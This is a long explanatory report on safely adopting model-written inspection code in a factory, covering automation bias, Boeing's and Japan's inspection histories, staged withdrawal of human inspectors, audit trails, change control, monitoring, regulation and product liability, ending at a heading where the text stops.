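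Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, although both groups had the same gauges.

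These effects would add up on the tray line. An inspector working without the code sees one defective tray in 200. An inspector who rechecks trays the code has passed sees about one in 10,000, a far lower rate than in Wolfe and colleagues' hardest condition, and knows that a machine has already approved every tray. If this doubled the inspector's miss rate to 40%, the number of defective trays missed by both the code and the inspector would double from 0.2 to 0.4 a day. Trained inspectors may do better than laboratory volunteers, but the factory should measure this rather than assume it.

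Adding known defective trays both measures the problem and reduces it. To make one tray in ten defective, the factory would have to add about 1,100 trays a day to a full recheck, which is hardly practical, but only about 110 if it rechecked one accepted tray in ten. Someone who examines a smaller sample properly may therefore find more defects than its size suggests.

### Boeing's plan to inspect less

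In January 2019 Boeing had just over 3,000 quality inspectors around Seattle and planned to cut about 450 inspector jobs that year, and perhaps as many again in 2020. *Boeing revamps quality control* (Gates, 2019) reports the company's reasons. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, a vice president who had come from the car industry, said inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects. Boeing wanted to prevent defects instead, with connectors that fit only one way and tools that record their own measurements. Mechanics would verify more of their own work and spend less time waiting for inspectors.

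The withdrawal was gradual in at least one case. When Boeing introduced an electronic tool to measure gaps where the 787's wing joins its body, inspectors checked every aircraft until the data showed few defects, then checked periodically. According to The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors*, the company described the checks it was removing as "second-layer inspections for stable processes" and said it would move the inspectors to work such as preventing defects.

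The machinists' union said it feared job losses, and its members also objected to the data. The union's newspaper accused Boeing of "essentially masking defects" by pressing inspectors to have faults fixed without writing them up, then using the lower defect counts to justify fewer inspections. One inspector told Gates that a defect had not gone away: "It's just stopped being documented." The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had recently confirmed that staff reworked some wire bundles after final acceptance without recording it. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases of people not following procedure.

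Boeing's 87% figure is weaker support for removing inspections than it first appears. Suppose a process creates 100 defects and inspectors catch 87, so 13 get through. Without inspectors, better tools would have to prevent 87 of the 100 to keep that number at 13. An internal chart that Gates obtained showed that defects fell 20% overall between 2017 and 2018, which would leave 80 defects with nobody to catch them. Boeing said it was choosing processes that already had few defects, and these may have improved by much more than the average. But it needed to show that improvement for each process, using data that did not depend on inspectors feeling free to record what they found.

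*Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), a memorandum by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes letters setting out the FAA's objections. In November 2017 the agency wrote that replacing physical inspections with "verifications" based on data did not meet its rules. In May 2021 it found no process describing how Boeing justified removing mandatory inspections, which is roughly what a safety case would have supplied. It also found that Boeing had given inspection authority to production staff who lacked the right training or certification.

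The union helped bring about that result. *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (Tully, 2024) reports that, by the union's count, Boeing removed 3,200 of 14,300 inspections per 737 Max between 2017 and 2019. In April 2019 the company agreed to let a union committee review the removals, and to restore an inspection if the committee could show that removing it had hurt quality. The committee took ten cases to the FAA in 2020, and the agency upheld all of them. The removal programme appears to have ended in 2021, though Boeing never announced its end. By early 2024 the company had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% above its pre-pandemic peak.

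This history is at most indirect evidence against inspection code. Boeing mostly replaced inspectors with sampling and with mechanics who checked their own work, and the FAA later acknowledged an apparent conflict of interest in this arrangement, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The tray code, by contrast, examines every tray and has no production target to meet. But the FAA also held that quality staff could not accept a functional test from documents alone, because someone who had not witnessed the test could not verify the data. The tray code's log has the same limitation, since it may record a length of 100 mm for a cable that nobody has measured.

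### Japan's rules for final vehicle inspection

In Japan, human misconduct in vehicle inspection became an argument for automating it. Carmakers, rather than the government, inspect each finished car against safety standards. From autumn 2017 it emerged that several had let unqualified staff do this work or had altered fuel-economy and emissions data. The transport ministry (MLIT) first tightened the rules for people. Its summary of the changes, *自動車型式指定規則の一部改正等の概要* (2018), describes requirements for carmakers to train and appoint their inspectors and to keep records that prevent or reveal tampering.

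The ministry's later guideline on automating final inspection, *完成検査の自動化ガイドライン* (MLIT, 2021), requires a machine that replaces human inspectors to be at least as accurate as they are and to refer doubtful cases to a person. Before relying on the equipment, the carmaker must run a trial comparing the machine's verdicts with the inspectors' and confirm that they agree about defective cars. The equipment must stop by itself when it detects a fault, and only a person may restart it. A named manager takes final responsibility for the verdicts.

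Four trials of AI inspection informed the guideline:

| Check | Company | Size of trial | Wrongly passed | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre type | Mazda | About 2,000 tyres | 0% | 0.09% |
| Lamps | Honda | About 600 cars | 0.15% | 0% |
| Stamped identification number | Honda | About 500 cars | 0% | 5.7% |
| Dashboard indicators | Honda | About 600 cars | 0% | 2% |

The only system that let defects through was also the only one that never returned "unknown", and work continued to bring its rate of missed defects down to 0%. Four trials can't prove a link, but a system that never asks for help with doubtful cases should be expected to pass some defects. But if the tray code left 5.7% of trays undecided, an operator would spend almost five hours a day on them.

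The zeros are less informative than they look, because the guideline does not give the number of defective cars or tyres in each trial. The guideline's minimum accuracy test for an AI system is one day's production with no escapes and reliable detection of every kind of defect seen in the past. On the tray line, a day's production includes 50 defective trays, and catching all 50 would rule out only miss rates above about 6%. A day's output of cars may include no wrong tyres.

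On November 30, 2021, the ministry changed the law to match. According to MLIT's *人工知能（AI）等を活用した自動車の完成検査を可能にします* (2021), a carmaker no longer needs a human inspector for any item it has registered for inspection by qualifying automatic equipment. The equipment must match the inspectors' accuracy, stop when it detects a fault and record results automatically, and the carmaker must appoint a responsible manager under written rules. Carmakers apply item by item, so a company might automate the tyre check and leave the lamps to people. Japanese carmakers can also read the conditions in advance, whereas Boeing and the FAA spent years disputing whether particular removals were acceptable.

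### Cameras beside people

Other manufacturers describe AI inspection mainly as a way to improve quality. Hsu (2026), in *'It can outthink me'*, reports that GE Appliances relies heavily on AI for quality and efficiency, and that the assembly lines at its cooking-appliance plant in LaFayette, Georgia, have camera systems trained to detect errors. Evertiq's *From inspiration to transformation* (2026) reports that Apator, a Polish meter maker, wanted to help its operators avoid mistakes at workstations where full automation made no economic sense.

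A camera that supports workers needs a much shorter safety case than one that replaces them, because an error it misses does no harm if the workers catch it anyway. The case still has to show that false alarms don't wear workers down and that workers keep looking for themselves, which students in Skitka and colleagues' study often failed to do. A factory can also move from support to replacement without deciding to. After the camera has worked well for a year, a worker may leave and not be replaced. The camera then does all the inspection under a safety case that assumed a person was checking too.

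### Withdrawing inspectors in stages

To avoid that, the tray factory can plan to withdraw its inspectors in four stages and agree on the criteria for each stage before the first one starts. The hours below allow ten seconds for each visual check and 30 seconds for each recheck with a ruler.

| Stage | What ships | Inspection work a day | Start when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | Trays that inspectors pass | 28 hours, plus rechecks | The code has passed its review, acceptance tests and trial | Rechecks contradict the 2% claim: correct the code and repeat the trial |
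| 2. Full human recheck | Trays that code and inspectors both pass | 29 hours | Shadow running has covered every shift, variant and cable supplier | The code passes a tray it did not inspect, or inspectors find more than 15 of its escapes in 30 days |
| 3. Rejects and a 10% sample | Trays that the code passes, or that an operator clears by measuring | 9 to 10 hours | Inspectors found at most 15 of the code's escapes in 30 days | The sample contains three escapes in a week |
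| 4. A 2% sample alone | Trays that the code passes | Under 2 hours | Three months at stage 3 without going back | The sample contains three escapes in a month |

The limit of 15 comes from the top claim. If the code missed 2%, about 30 defective trays would reach the inspectors in 30 days. Inspectors who found 80% of these would find 24 on average, and the chance of their finding 15 or fewer would be about 3%. The calculation depends on the 80% figure, so the factory has to measure the share inspectors find during this stage, using trays known to be defective.

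The limits for the samples have to separate bad luck from a real decline in the code's performance. At one escape a day, a 10% sample contains three or more escapes in about one week in 30. If the code became as unreliable as people and let ten defects through each day, the sample would contain three or more in 97% of weeks. These figures assume that the person examining the sample catches every defect.

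With a smaller sample, the factory learns later that the code is accepting bad trays. When a person examines one in ten accepted trays, the code accepts an average of ten bad trays for each one that appears in the sample. At one in fifty, the average is fifty. The manufacturer can compare the cost of those extra bad trays with the eight hours of work a day that stage 4 saves. At stage 4 the factory also scraps the rejected trays or recovers their parts, though about 100 of the trays rejected each day are good, and an operator still handles every tray the code can't decide on. Some factories will find it cheaper to stay at stage 3.

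The full human recheck should return from any later stage, whatever the counts, after events such as an unlisted defect that could hurt someone or any fault that lets trays through uninspected. An inspector should be able to order this without the plant manager's permission, and should have the same access to the data as the people who want to move to the next stage. According to IAM, the machinists' union, union representatives at Boeing won similar access and used it to get inspections restored on thousands of precisely drilled holes.

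Going back to human inspection also takes people, since a full recheck needs about 28 hours of inspection a day, or seven inspectors working no more than four hours each. If the factory has let them go, its only fallback is to stop the line. It can keep former inspectors in practice by giving them other jobs and having them take turns examining the daily sample, and by running the line for one day each quarter with every tray inspected by hand. For the heater's earth lead, the mechanical gauge stays in place at every stage, and the person from outside the project approves each move.

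## Monitoring, changes and records once the code is in use

The tray's safety case covers version 12 of the code, running with approved settings under a particular camera and lamp. Six months after the factory withdraws its inspectors, a customer returns a tray with a red cable in a blue connector and asks how it passed. The factory can answer only if it kept records of which code was running, what the code measured and who had changed it.

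### What an auditor needs to reconstruct one verdict

| Record | What the auditor learns from it |
|---|---|
| Specification version | What the code was supposed to do that day |
| Prompt, with the model's name and version | Where the code came from, and which other programs came from the same request |
| Hash of the program and its settings | Exactly which file and limits the station was using |
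| Versions of Python, the image library and the operating system | Whether an update could have changed a measurement |
| Camera, lens and lamp settings | Whether the image was like those in the trial |
| Review form, test results and trial results | What evidence supported this version |
| Approver, date and reason | Who accepted that evidence |
| Each tray's number, time, image, measurements and verdict | What happened to this tray |

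A hash is a file's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single character.

The log entry for the returned tray might look like this, with the program's hash shortened:

```
tray 4471823   2026-09-14 10:32:07   program a91f07
cables 1   length 99.6 mm   cable hue 2   connector hue 238   hue limit 350   PASS
```

Hues are angles on a colour wheel, with red near 0 degrees, green near 120 and blue near 240. The cable and connector were 124 degrees apart, measured the shorter way round the wheel, so the camera had detected the mismatch, but the limit was too loose to reject it. If the log contained only the word PASS, the auditor would have to suspect the camera, the program and the settings.

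These records need little storage. At 200 bytes a tray, the log grows by 2 megabytes a day. Images of 2 megabytes each add 20 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard disk.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) also recommends recording the software's intended use and every problem found in testing, with its resolution. The list of problems is a good place to start an investigation, because somebody may have dismissed an early sign of the fault. The agency prefers the software's own logs to screenshots and paper copies.

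### Why saving the prompt is not enough

A factory that saves only the prompt may be unable to regenerate the same program. In the LogiCode experiment, GPT-4 wrote varying programs from identical instructions, and the provider may since have withdrawn the model. A local model with fixed settings is more repeatable, but a coding agent's output also depends on the files and test results it processed while writing the code. An engineer may then have corrected a line by hand, so even an exact repeat of the model's output might not match the program the station ran, which is what the auditor needs to know.

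The factory should therefore store the approved file where neither the engineer nor the coding agent can overwrite it. At every start and every change of shift, the station can calculate the hash of its program and settings and compare it with the approved one. If the hashes differ, the station returns CANNOT DECIDE for every tray. Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, a copy of proposed European rules for computers in drug manufacturing, suggests printing the hash on the signature page when someone signs an electronic record on paper, which ties the reviewer's signature to one exact file.

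The prompt is still worth keeping because, if the words "a cable" caused a fault, the factory can search for every other program that a model wrote from the same wording.

### Twelve days without a colour check

Version 12 fails a tray if the hues of its cable and connector differ by more than 30 degrees. A new supplier's blue cables are slightly greener, so a technician tries to raise the limit to 35 degrees on the operator's screen but types 350. Two hues cannot be more than 180 degrees apart, so no tray can now fail the colour rule. This factory's hash check doesn't detect the change because it covers only the program file, which is unchanged.

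The customer complains 12 days later, after 120,000 trays. Better sorting has halved the rate of colour faults to 0.05%, or 5 trays a day, so about 60 mismatched trays have got past inspection. Chance alone could make the number anything from 45 to 75.

The audit trail records the technician's name, the old and new values and the time of the edit, so the factory knows when the 12 days began. Without that entry, the factory would have to doubt every tray since the last time anyone saw the colour check work, which would mean 900,000 trays if that was 90 days ago.

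The factory stops shipping, restores the approved limit and holds whatever is still in the warehouse. Before looking for the bad trays, it should rerun the stored images through the code with the wrong limit and compare the results with the logged verdicts. If all 120,000 match, the archive contains the images and program that produced those verdicts. A mismatch means something else changed too.

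Next, the factory runs the code with the correct limit. At a tenth of a second per image, this takes a little over three hours. Suppose the code flags nearly all of the 60 mismatched trays, along with 240 good ones whose greener cables exceed the limit. A person can review these 300 images in 50 minutes and send customers a list of about 60 tray numbers. Because the log includes both hues, the factory could also apply the rule to the logged numbers without opening an image.

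Quarantining everything would mean recalling the trays that had already shipped and checking all 120,000 by hand, which would take 333 hours at ten seconds each. Inspectors who missed 20% of defects would overlook 12 of the 60, though a wrong colour is easier to see than most defects. For a cosmetic fault, re-running the code is clearly better.

But it works only if the images are sound. If the lamp had been at fault instead of the limit, every stored image would have the same false colours, and no correction to the code could recover the true ones. Heavy image compression can alter colours too. The packing department also has to record which box each tray went into. If it records only which customer received each box, and each box contains 100 trays, customers may have to open 60 boxes and look through 6,000 trays.

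The factory should make the opposite choice for the heater's earth lead. If an edit disabled the check on the lead's length, the factory should recall every heater it could reach and measure every lead, because one missed faulty lead could electrocute somebody. The stored images would still help the factory decide which customers to call first.

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the current EU text on computers in medicine manufacturing, says the manufacturer should find the root cause of a critical incident and base corrective and preventive action on it. Blaming the technician's typing would not stop the next technician from making the same mistake. It would be better to make the screen reject any limit outside 20 to 40 degrees and to include the settings in the hash. The draft revision would also have systems warn users when they enter an implausible critical value.

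### Which changes need which tests

The technician's edit changed the inspection, although nobody touched the code. Under change control, one person proposes each change in writing, another approves it, and the factory repeats the tests whose results the change could affect.

The factory can test a new threshold or library on stored images, because the change affects only what happens after the camera takes the picture. A new lamp changes the pictures themselves, so the factory needs to test it on real trays.

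| Change | What to repeat before relying on it |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Review of the changed value, all acceptance tests, and a run on stored images that nobody used to choose the value |
| Library or operating system | All acceptance tests, and a comparison of every measurement on stored images |
| Lamp | Lighting check and known defective trays at the station, then a day of full human recheck; a new type of lamp needs a new trial |
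| Camera or lens | Calibration, a trial on real trays and shadow running |
| Product variant | Specification, approval, tests, and a trial on the new variant |
| Regenerated code | Everything: the reviewer's trace, acceptance tests, a trial on fresh trays and shadow running |

A factory that compares only verdicts before and after a library update can miss the update's effect. Suppose a new version of the image library smooths edges differently and adds 0.2 mm to every measured length. Few verdicts change, because most cables are far from a limit. But a cable of 94.5 mm, which used to pass 16% of the time, now passes 27%. The factory would easily see the shift if it compared the measured lengths.

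Small changes also add up. If five updates each add 0.1 mm, the 94.5 mm cable passes half the time, even though no single update looked serious. Under the draft that Part 11 Solutions reproduces, periodic reviews should assess the combined effect of several changes and look for undocumented ones. For the tray, each new version should therefore be compared with version 12 as well as with the version just before it.

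Installing security updates conflicts with keeping code frozen. Under the draft, manufacturers should install security patches promptly, sometimes immediately, and isolate unpatched systems from networks where relevant. If a camera station needs no internet connection, the manufacturer can isolate it and save its updates for a planned test day.

### Urgent fixes and newer models

If the code starts rejecting every tray at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, the shift can safely stop the line, call in people to inspect the trays, or, if a recent change caused the trouble, go back to the last approved version. It should not ask a model to repair the code and then ship the trays that the repaired code passes.

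If production has to continue on a temporary fix, the trays it inspects can stay in the warehouse until it passes the full tests. Staff can find these trays in the log by the program's hash. Two people should approve the fix, and the station should automatically stop using it after 24 hours, or about 10,000 trays, because temporary fixes otherwise tend to become permanent. The draft annex permits conditional approval before every test criterion is met, provided a written assessment shows that the gaps cannot affect product quality or patient safety.

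If a newer model rewrites a program, the result counts as new code, even if the engineer asked only for a tidier version. Suppose the old program returns CANNOT DECIDE when it can't identify a colour, but the rewrite treats two "unknown" colours as a match. If both colours are unknown on one tray in 20,000, comparing the two programs on 1,000 stored images has only about a 5% chance of including such a tray.

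Running both programs on a million stored images is a stronger test, and a person can examine every disagreement. But agreement proves little about defects that both programs miss, such as a hidden cable. The rewritten code therefore needs to go through the whole sequence again, including a test on at least 299 defective trays to support a miss rate below 1%. A factory should not rewrite working code only because a better model exists.

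American makers of the highest-risk medical devices may also have to tell the regulator when they change the production software for an approved device. According to FDA's summary of the rules, they generally need to submit a 30-day notice if the change could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that compromises safety. Other changes may go into an annual report.

### Challenge trays and control charts

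Inspection can get worse without any edit to the code, as dust collects on the lens or the camera works loose. Challenge trays are the simplest check. At the start of each shift, an operator sends through one tray for each known kind of defect, including a mismatched colour, and confirms that the machinery removes every one. A wrong-colour challenge tray would have exposed the technician's edit within eight hours. If the factory also holds each shift's output until the next challenge succeeds, a fault that persists until then can't reach a customer.

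Challenge trays are much slower to reveal a partial fault. If the code begins to miss one wrong-colour tray in five, three challenges a day have a 49% chance of revealing the fault on the first day and an 87% chance within three days. Handling also frays the trays' cables and light fades them, so somebody should measure the set every month.

A control chart plots a daily figure between limits that ordinary variation rarely crosses, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. With fewer colour faults, version 12 normally rejects about 144 trays a day, or 1.44%. The standard deviation is

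√(10,000 × 0.0144 × 0.9856) = 11.9

which puts the limits at about 108 and 180. When the technician disabled the colour rule, rejects fell from 144 to 139 a day. Even over 12 days the shortfall of 60 is only about one and a half standard deviations, so the chart would probably never have raised an alarm.

A separate count of colour rejects would have revealed the fault almost immediately. These rejects normally average five a day, so a day with none happens by chance about once in 148 days, and the chance of two such days in a row is about 1 in 22,000. The factory should therefore chart rejects for each reason as well as the total.

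Charts of raw measurements can reveal drift before it changes many verdicts. The station measures a printed 100 mm mark on every tray, with a scatter of 0.5 mm. The average of 10,000 readings has a standard error of 0.005 mm, so a shift of 0.1 mm stands out, although the station's own check allows 1 mm. If the mark and the cables both appear 0.1% longer, the camera has probably moved, but if only the cables do, the cutter has changed. Real averages vary more than this standard error implies, because cables come in batches, so the engineer should set the chart's limits from several weeks of data.

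Each alarm needs a named person on every shift who can stop the line without asking a manager, and a deputy to cover for them. About seven trays pass every minute, so stopping the line automatically after ten minutes without a response limits the damage to about 70 trays. The draft annex would require whoever acknowledges a critical alarm to record why in a log that production staff can't edit. It would also require someone to review later whether the response was timely.

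People will learn to ignore the alarms if there are too many charts. With three-standard-deviation limits, 20 independent daily charts produce a false alarm about every 19 days, which a shift can investigate properly, but 200 would produce one about every other day.

### When the reject rate falls

Of the 144 trays usually rejected each day, about 44 are defective and 100 are good. If rejects fall to 100 a day, production could have stopped making defective trays, or the code could equally have stopped catching them while still rejecting the 100 good ones. The total is the same in both cases, so a manager who sees the fall will probably welcome it either way.

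| Evidence | Better production | Blind camera |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge trays | The code still rejects them all | Some or all pass |
| Measured cable lengths | Fewer near the limits, while readings of the printed mark stay the same | Readings blur, repeat or shift, often for the mark as well |
| 2% sample of accepted trays | Almost no defects | About 0.9 defective trays a day |
| Maintenance log | Somebody repaired the cutter or improved the sorting | No change that would explain fewer defects |

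The challenge trays come first because they take only minutes. The sample is slower but includes kinds of defect that the challenge set may lack. If the camera can't detect defects, checking a 2% sample has a 59% chance of catching a defective tray on the first day and a 93% chance within three days, assuming that the inspector recognises it. The factory should hold its trays until the evidence shows that production has improved.

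Better production also makes the code harder to monitor. If only five defective trays a day remain and the code misses them all, the 2% sample would take about ten days to include one. The factory depends more on challenge trays as real defects become rarer, and should add more of them.

### What drug and device makers have to record

The tray factory keeps these records for its own protection, but makers of drugs and medical devices must by law validate production software and keep records. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 820 requires device manufacturers to validate such software for its intended use. FDA's non-binding software assurance guidance explains how to do this. The current version, dated February 3, 2026, replaced one from September 2025.

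The FDA recommends more rigorous evidence where a software failure could foreseeably compromise safety. This group generally includes software that judges products "with limited or no additional human awareness or review". In one FDA example, software that delivers materials to production is intermediate-risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, and high-risk if the software does the checking. If the tray were part of a medical device and a defect could hurt a patient, the same code might become high-risk once the inspectors left. The agency suggests scripted tests with recorded steps and expected results for high-risk functions, and allows more informal exploratory testing for others.

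The guidance gives the example of a debugger that helps a programmer and plays no part in production, and FDA does not apply quality-system obligations to it. By the same reasoning, a model that finishes writing the code before production starts would probably not need validation, but the code would. IEC 61508 is stricter, since it calls for separate evidence for any tool whose output contributes to a safety function.

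Another American regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, sets the conditions under which FDA accepts electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper. It generally applies when a manufacturer electronically keeps a document that Part 820 requires. It would cover test results showing that the inspection code works, but not a routine start-up log that nobody needs as evidence. FDA has said it will not enforce some of Part 11's own validation requirements, but manufacturers must still validate production software.

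In Europe, the 2011 version of Annex 11 applies to computers in medicine manufacturing. Its opening principle is that replacing manual work with a computer should not reduce quality or increase overall risk. The draft revision keeps this principle and is much more specific about records.

| Subject | Annex 11 in force | Draft revision | Sensible minimum for the cosmetic tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Consider one, according to risk | Automatic wherever users can change data or settings; nobody can edit it | Automatic log of every change to settings |
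| Reason for a change | Document it for relevant data | The system prompts for it | One typed line |
| Review of the trail | Regular | By someone not involved in the work, normally before a batch ships | By the quality engineer, before each shipment |
| User accounts | Access for authorised people only | Personal; shared accounts may only read | Personal for anyone who can change a limit |
| Breakdown | A tested manual or other alternative | A tested recovery plan with a time limit | One day of manual inspection each quarter |

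According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the revision also strengthens control of suppliers and security. The consultation drew about 2,900 comments on Annex 11, and the drafting group expected to finish reviewing them over the summer (Paris, *European GMP Regulations*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency's *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of sending the final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

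That date may slip. GMP Publishing's *EMA* (2026) reports that the related annex on validation has moved from December 2026 to April 2028. GMP Compliance's *Audit Trail*, which advertises an event in late October 2026, still treats the 2011 text as the valid one. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) shows that the companion annex on AI was still a draft on November 17. A drug maker should comply with the 2011 text but plan new stations around the draft, because adding an audit trail to an old station is difficult.

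On October 1, 2026, PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicine inspectorates, replaced its 2007 recommendations on validation. The new edition covers change control and data integrity more fully, according to GMP Publishing's *PIC/S* (2026).

An unregulated factory can skip much of this, such as making people log in again for every signature. But it should still give each person their own account. If a whole shift shares one login, the audit trail will list only "operator" for the change from 30 to 350, and nobody will know whom to ask about it. Some stations also have no field for entering the reason for a change, a problem GMP Compliance includes in its questions for industry experts and inspectors. On the tray line, a paper logbook beside the screen would be enough.

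The timing of the review matters most. A quality engineer who read the list of changes once a week would have found the edit within seven days, after at most 35 escapes. Reading the list before each shipment would have stopped the trays before any left, and it takes a minute or two when there have been only a couple of changes.

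## Which laws apply and who answers for an error

Good records can show how a defective tray passed inspection, but they don't settle who pays for the harm. Suppose the tray factory also assembles the heater, which uses the cable in the tray as its earth lead. In March 2027, a frayed end makes the camera read a 93 mm lead as 97 mm, so the code passes it, and the mechanical gauge misses it too. A year later, the lead pulls loose, a second fault makes the heater's metal case live, and a customer gets a severe electric shock.

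### The manufacturer's liability to the customer

In the EU, the claim would come under a new Product Liability Directive. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The law firm Covington (2025) reports that member states have until that date to update their national laws to match. A heater placed on the market on December 1, 2026, stays under the 1985 directive, even if it injures someone years later.

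Under both directives the manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault. The customer has to prove only that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A trial in which the code caught all 299 short leads would show that the factory was careful, but it would not remove this liability. Manufacturers are generally not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that exception would not cover a short lead, which anyone could have found with a ruler.

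Most US states have a similar rule for manufacturing defects. A product that departs from its intended design is defective, however much care went into making it. The customer may also claim negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and proof of reckless conduct can lead to punitive damages. The factory's reviews, trials and safety case can help it defend against claims of negligence or recklessness. In the EU, national law governs claims based on fault or breach of contract, and *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves that law in place.

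A well-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose 10 heater leads a day are too short and the code misses 2% of them, so 73 a year get through. If one in 100 of those injures someone, at an average cost of $500,000, the expected harm is $365,000 a year. A mechanical gauge that catches 95% of the leads the code misses would prevent about $347,000 of that harm. If the gauge costs $20,000 a year, leaving it out is negligent by this test. Adding a full human recheck would take 27 hours of labor a day at $30 an hour, or nearly $300,000 a year, and prevent at most the remaining $18,000 of harm. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and a document that puts a price on injuries may anger them. But a manufacturer that has never compared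 the options will struggle to explain why it had no gauge.

An injured person in the EU has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. The factory could therefore face a claim over this heater until 2037. Keeping every tray image for ten years would take about 73 terabytes of storage.

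Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the new directive also introduces duties to disclose evidence. If a manufacturer fails to produce evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A stored image that shows the short lead will help the customer's case, but the manufacturer's position may be even weaker if it can't produce the image.

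None of this applies to a tray whose only fault is a red cable in a blue connector. Nobody is hurt, so the buyer's claim is for breach of contract and usually ends in a replacement or a refund.

### Claims against the other companies

The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable. The earth lead is a component of the heater, so if an outside supplier cut it too short, the customer can claim the full amount from either the supplier or the heater's manufacturer. The inspection code stays in the factory, so it is not a component of the heater. That makes it harder for the customer to claim from the integrator that built the station, the vendor of its vision software or the provider of the model.

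A lawyer could argue instead that the inspection program is a defective product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, Recital 13 of the directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, and an injured person need not have bought the product to make a claim. Courts have yet to test this argument under the new directive. It has some chance of succeeding against an integrator that supplied the finished program. If the factory generated the program itself, the argument would make the factory liable, because a company that develops a product for its own use also counts as its manufacturer.

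The model provider is further removed from the injury. Its model is software, but the few dozen lines of Python that the model returned may not be a product, because Recital 13 excludes information, such as "the mere source code of software". Even if a court treated the model as the product, the customer would have to show that it was defective, even though the provider had probably warned users to check its code. The customer would also have to show that the model caused the injury, even though people at the factory had reviewed, tested and approved the program.

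American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, so a US claim against the integrator or vendor would more likely rest on negligence. The claim would be strongest if the company knew of a danger, such as a bug that overstates the length of short cables, and did not disclose it.

### What contracts can change

The manufacturer will usually pay the customer first and then try to recover the money from its suppliers. It is unlikely to recover much from the model provider. Under standard business terms, providers typically supply language models "as is", make the customer responsible for checking the output, and cap their own liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If the manufacturer paid $3,000 for the model and the injury and recall cost $2 million, it could recover at most $3,000 under such a cap, and only after showing that the provider broke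 the contract. Some providers promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but that promise doesn't cover losses from a missing inspection rule.

Such terms don't bind the person who got the shock, because that person never agreed to them. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that under the new directive, companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to injured people, only to agree on how to share the cost among themselves.

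The contract with the integrator deserves more attention because the factory can negotiate it. American courts generally don't let one business sue another in negligence for purely financial losses that their contract could have covered, so if the contract doesn't mention recalls, the factory may have to pay for them itself. A promise of "reliable inspection" is much harder to enforce than a promise that the station will catch all 299 short leads in an acceptance trial.

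The contract should also state who owns the specification and who may change the code after handover. An integrator that builds exactly what a faulty specification describes has probably fulfilled the contract.

### The engineer who approved the code

The approving engineer is not the manufacturer, so the manufacturer's no-fault liability doesn't apply to them. The customer could accuse the engineer of negligence, but employers generally answer for mistakes employees make in the course of their work, and are more likely to have the money or insurance to pay. German labour courts also limit what an employer can recover from an employee after an ordinary mistake. An independent consultant has less protection and needs separate insurance.

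An engineer who knowingly approves a dangerous program, or signs for a review that never happened, may face dismissal or prosecution. This is another reason for reviewers to record on the form the work they did instead of promising that the code is correct.

### FDA's letter to Purolea

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already warned a manufacturer that relied on AI without checking its output. Its letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), went to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The firm had told FDA investigators that it used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which tell staff how to make and check each batch.

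FDA found that Purolea's quality unit, which is responsible for approving or rejecting drugs, did not adequately oversee production. FDA wrote that a firm using AI to help create documents must review them to make sure they are accurate and comply with the rules. Purolea's failure to do so violated an existing regulation, 21 CFR 211.22(c).

Purolea had also distributed its drugs without first showing that its process reliably made products that met their specifications, a step called process validation. When investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it. FDA treated this as an example of overreliance on AI. The firm has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI to help it comply, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear the AI's output.

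The case concerned documents rather than inspection code, and the firm's problems went beyond its use of AI. Investigators saw insects and filth, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how FDA would treat a careful company that used a model to write one inspection program.

Part of its reasoning still applies. The specification for a drug maker's inspection code is also a quality document, so letting a model set its limits without review would probably break the same regulation. FDA did not accept the agent's failure to mention a requirement as an excuse. A model asked for three tray rules may well return three good ones without mentioning that a drug or device maker must validate them. The agency also relied on rules that predate language models, so manufacturers can't assume they are free to act until rules specific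 to AI-written code appear.

Hiring an integrator would not relieve the manufacturer of responsibility either. FDA reminded Purolea that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, which stays responsible for its drugs regardless of its agreements with them.

### Whether frozen code is legally AI

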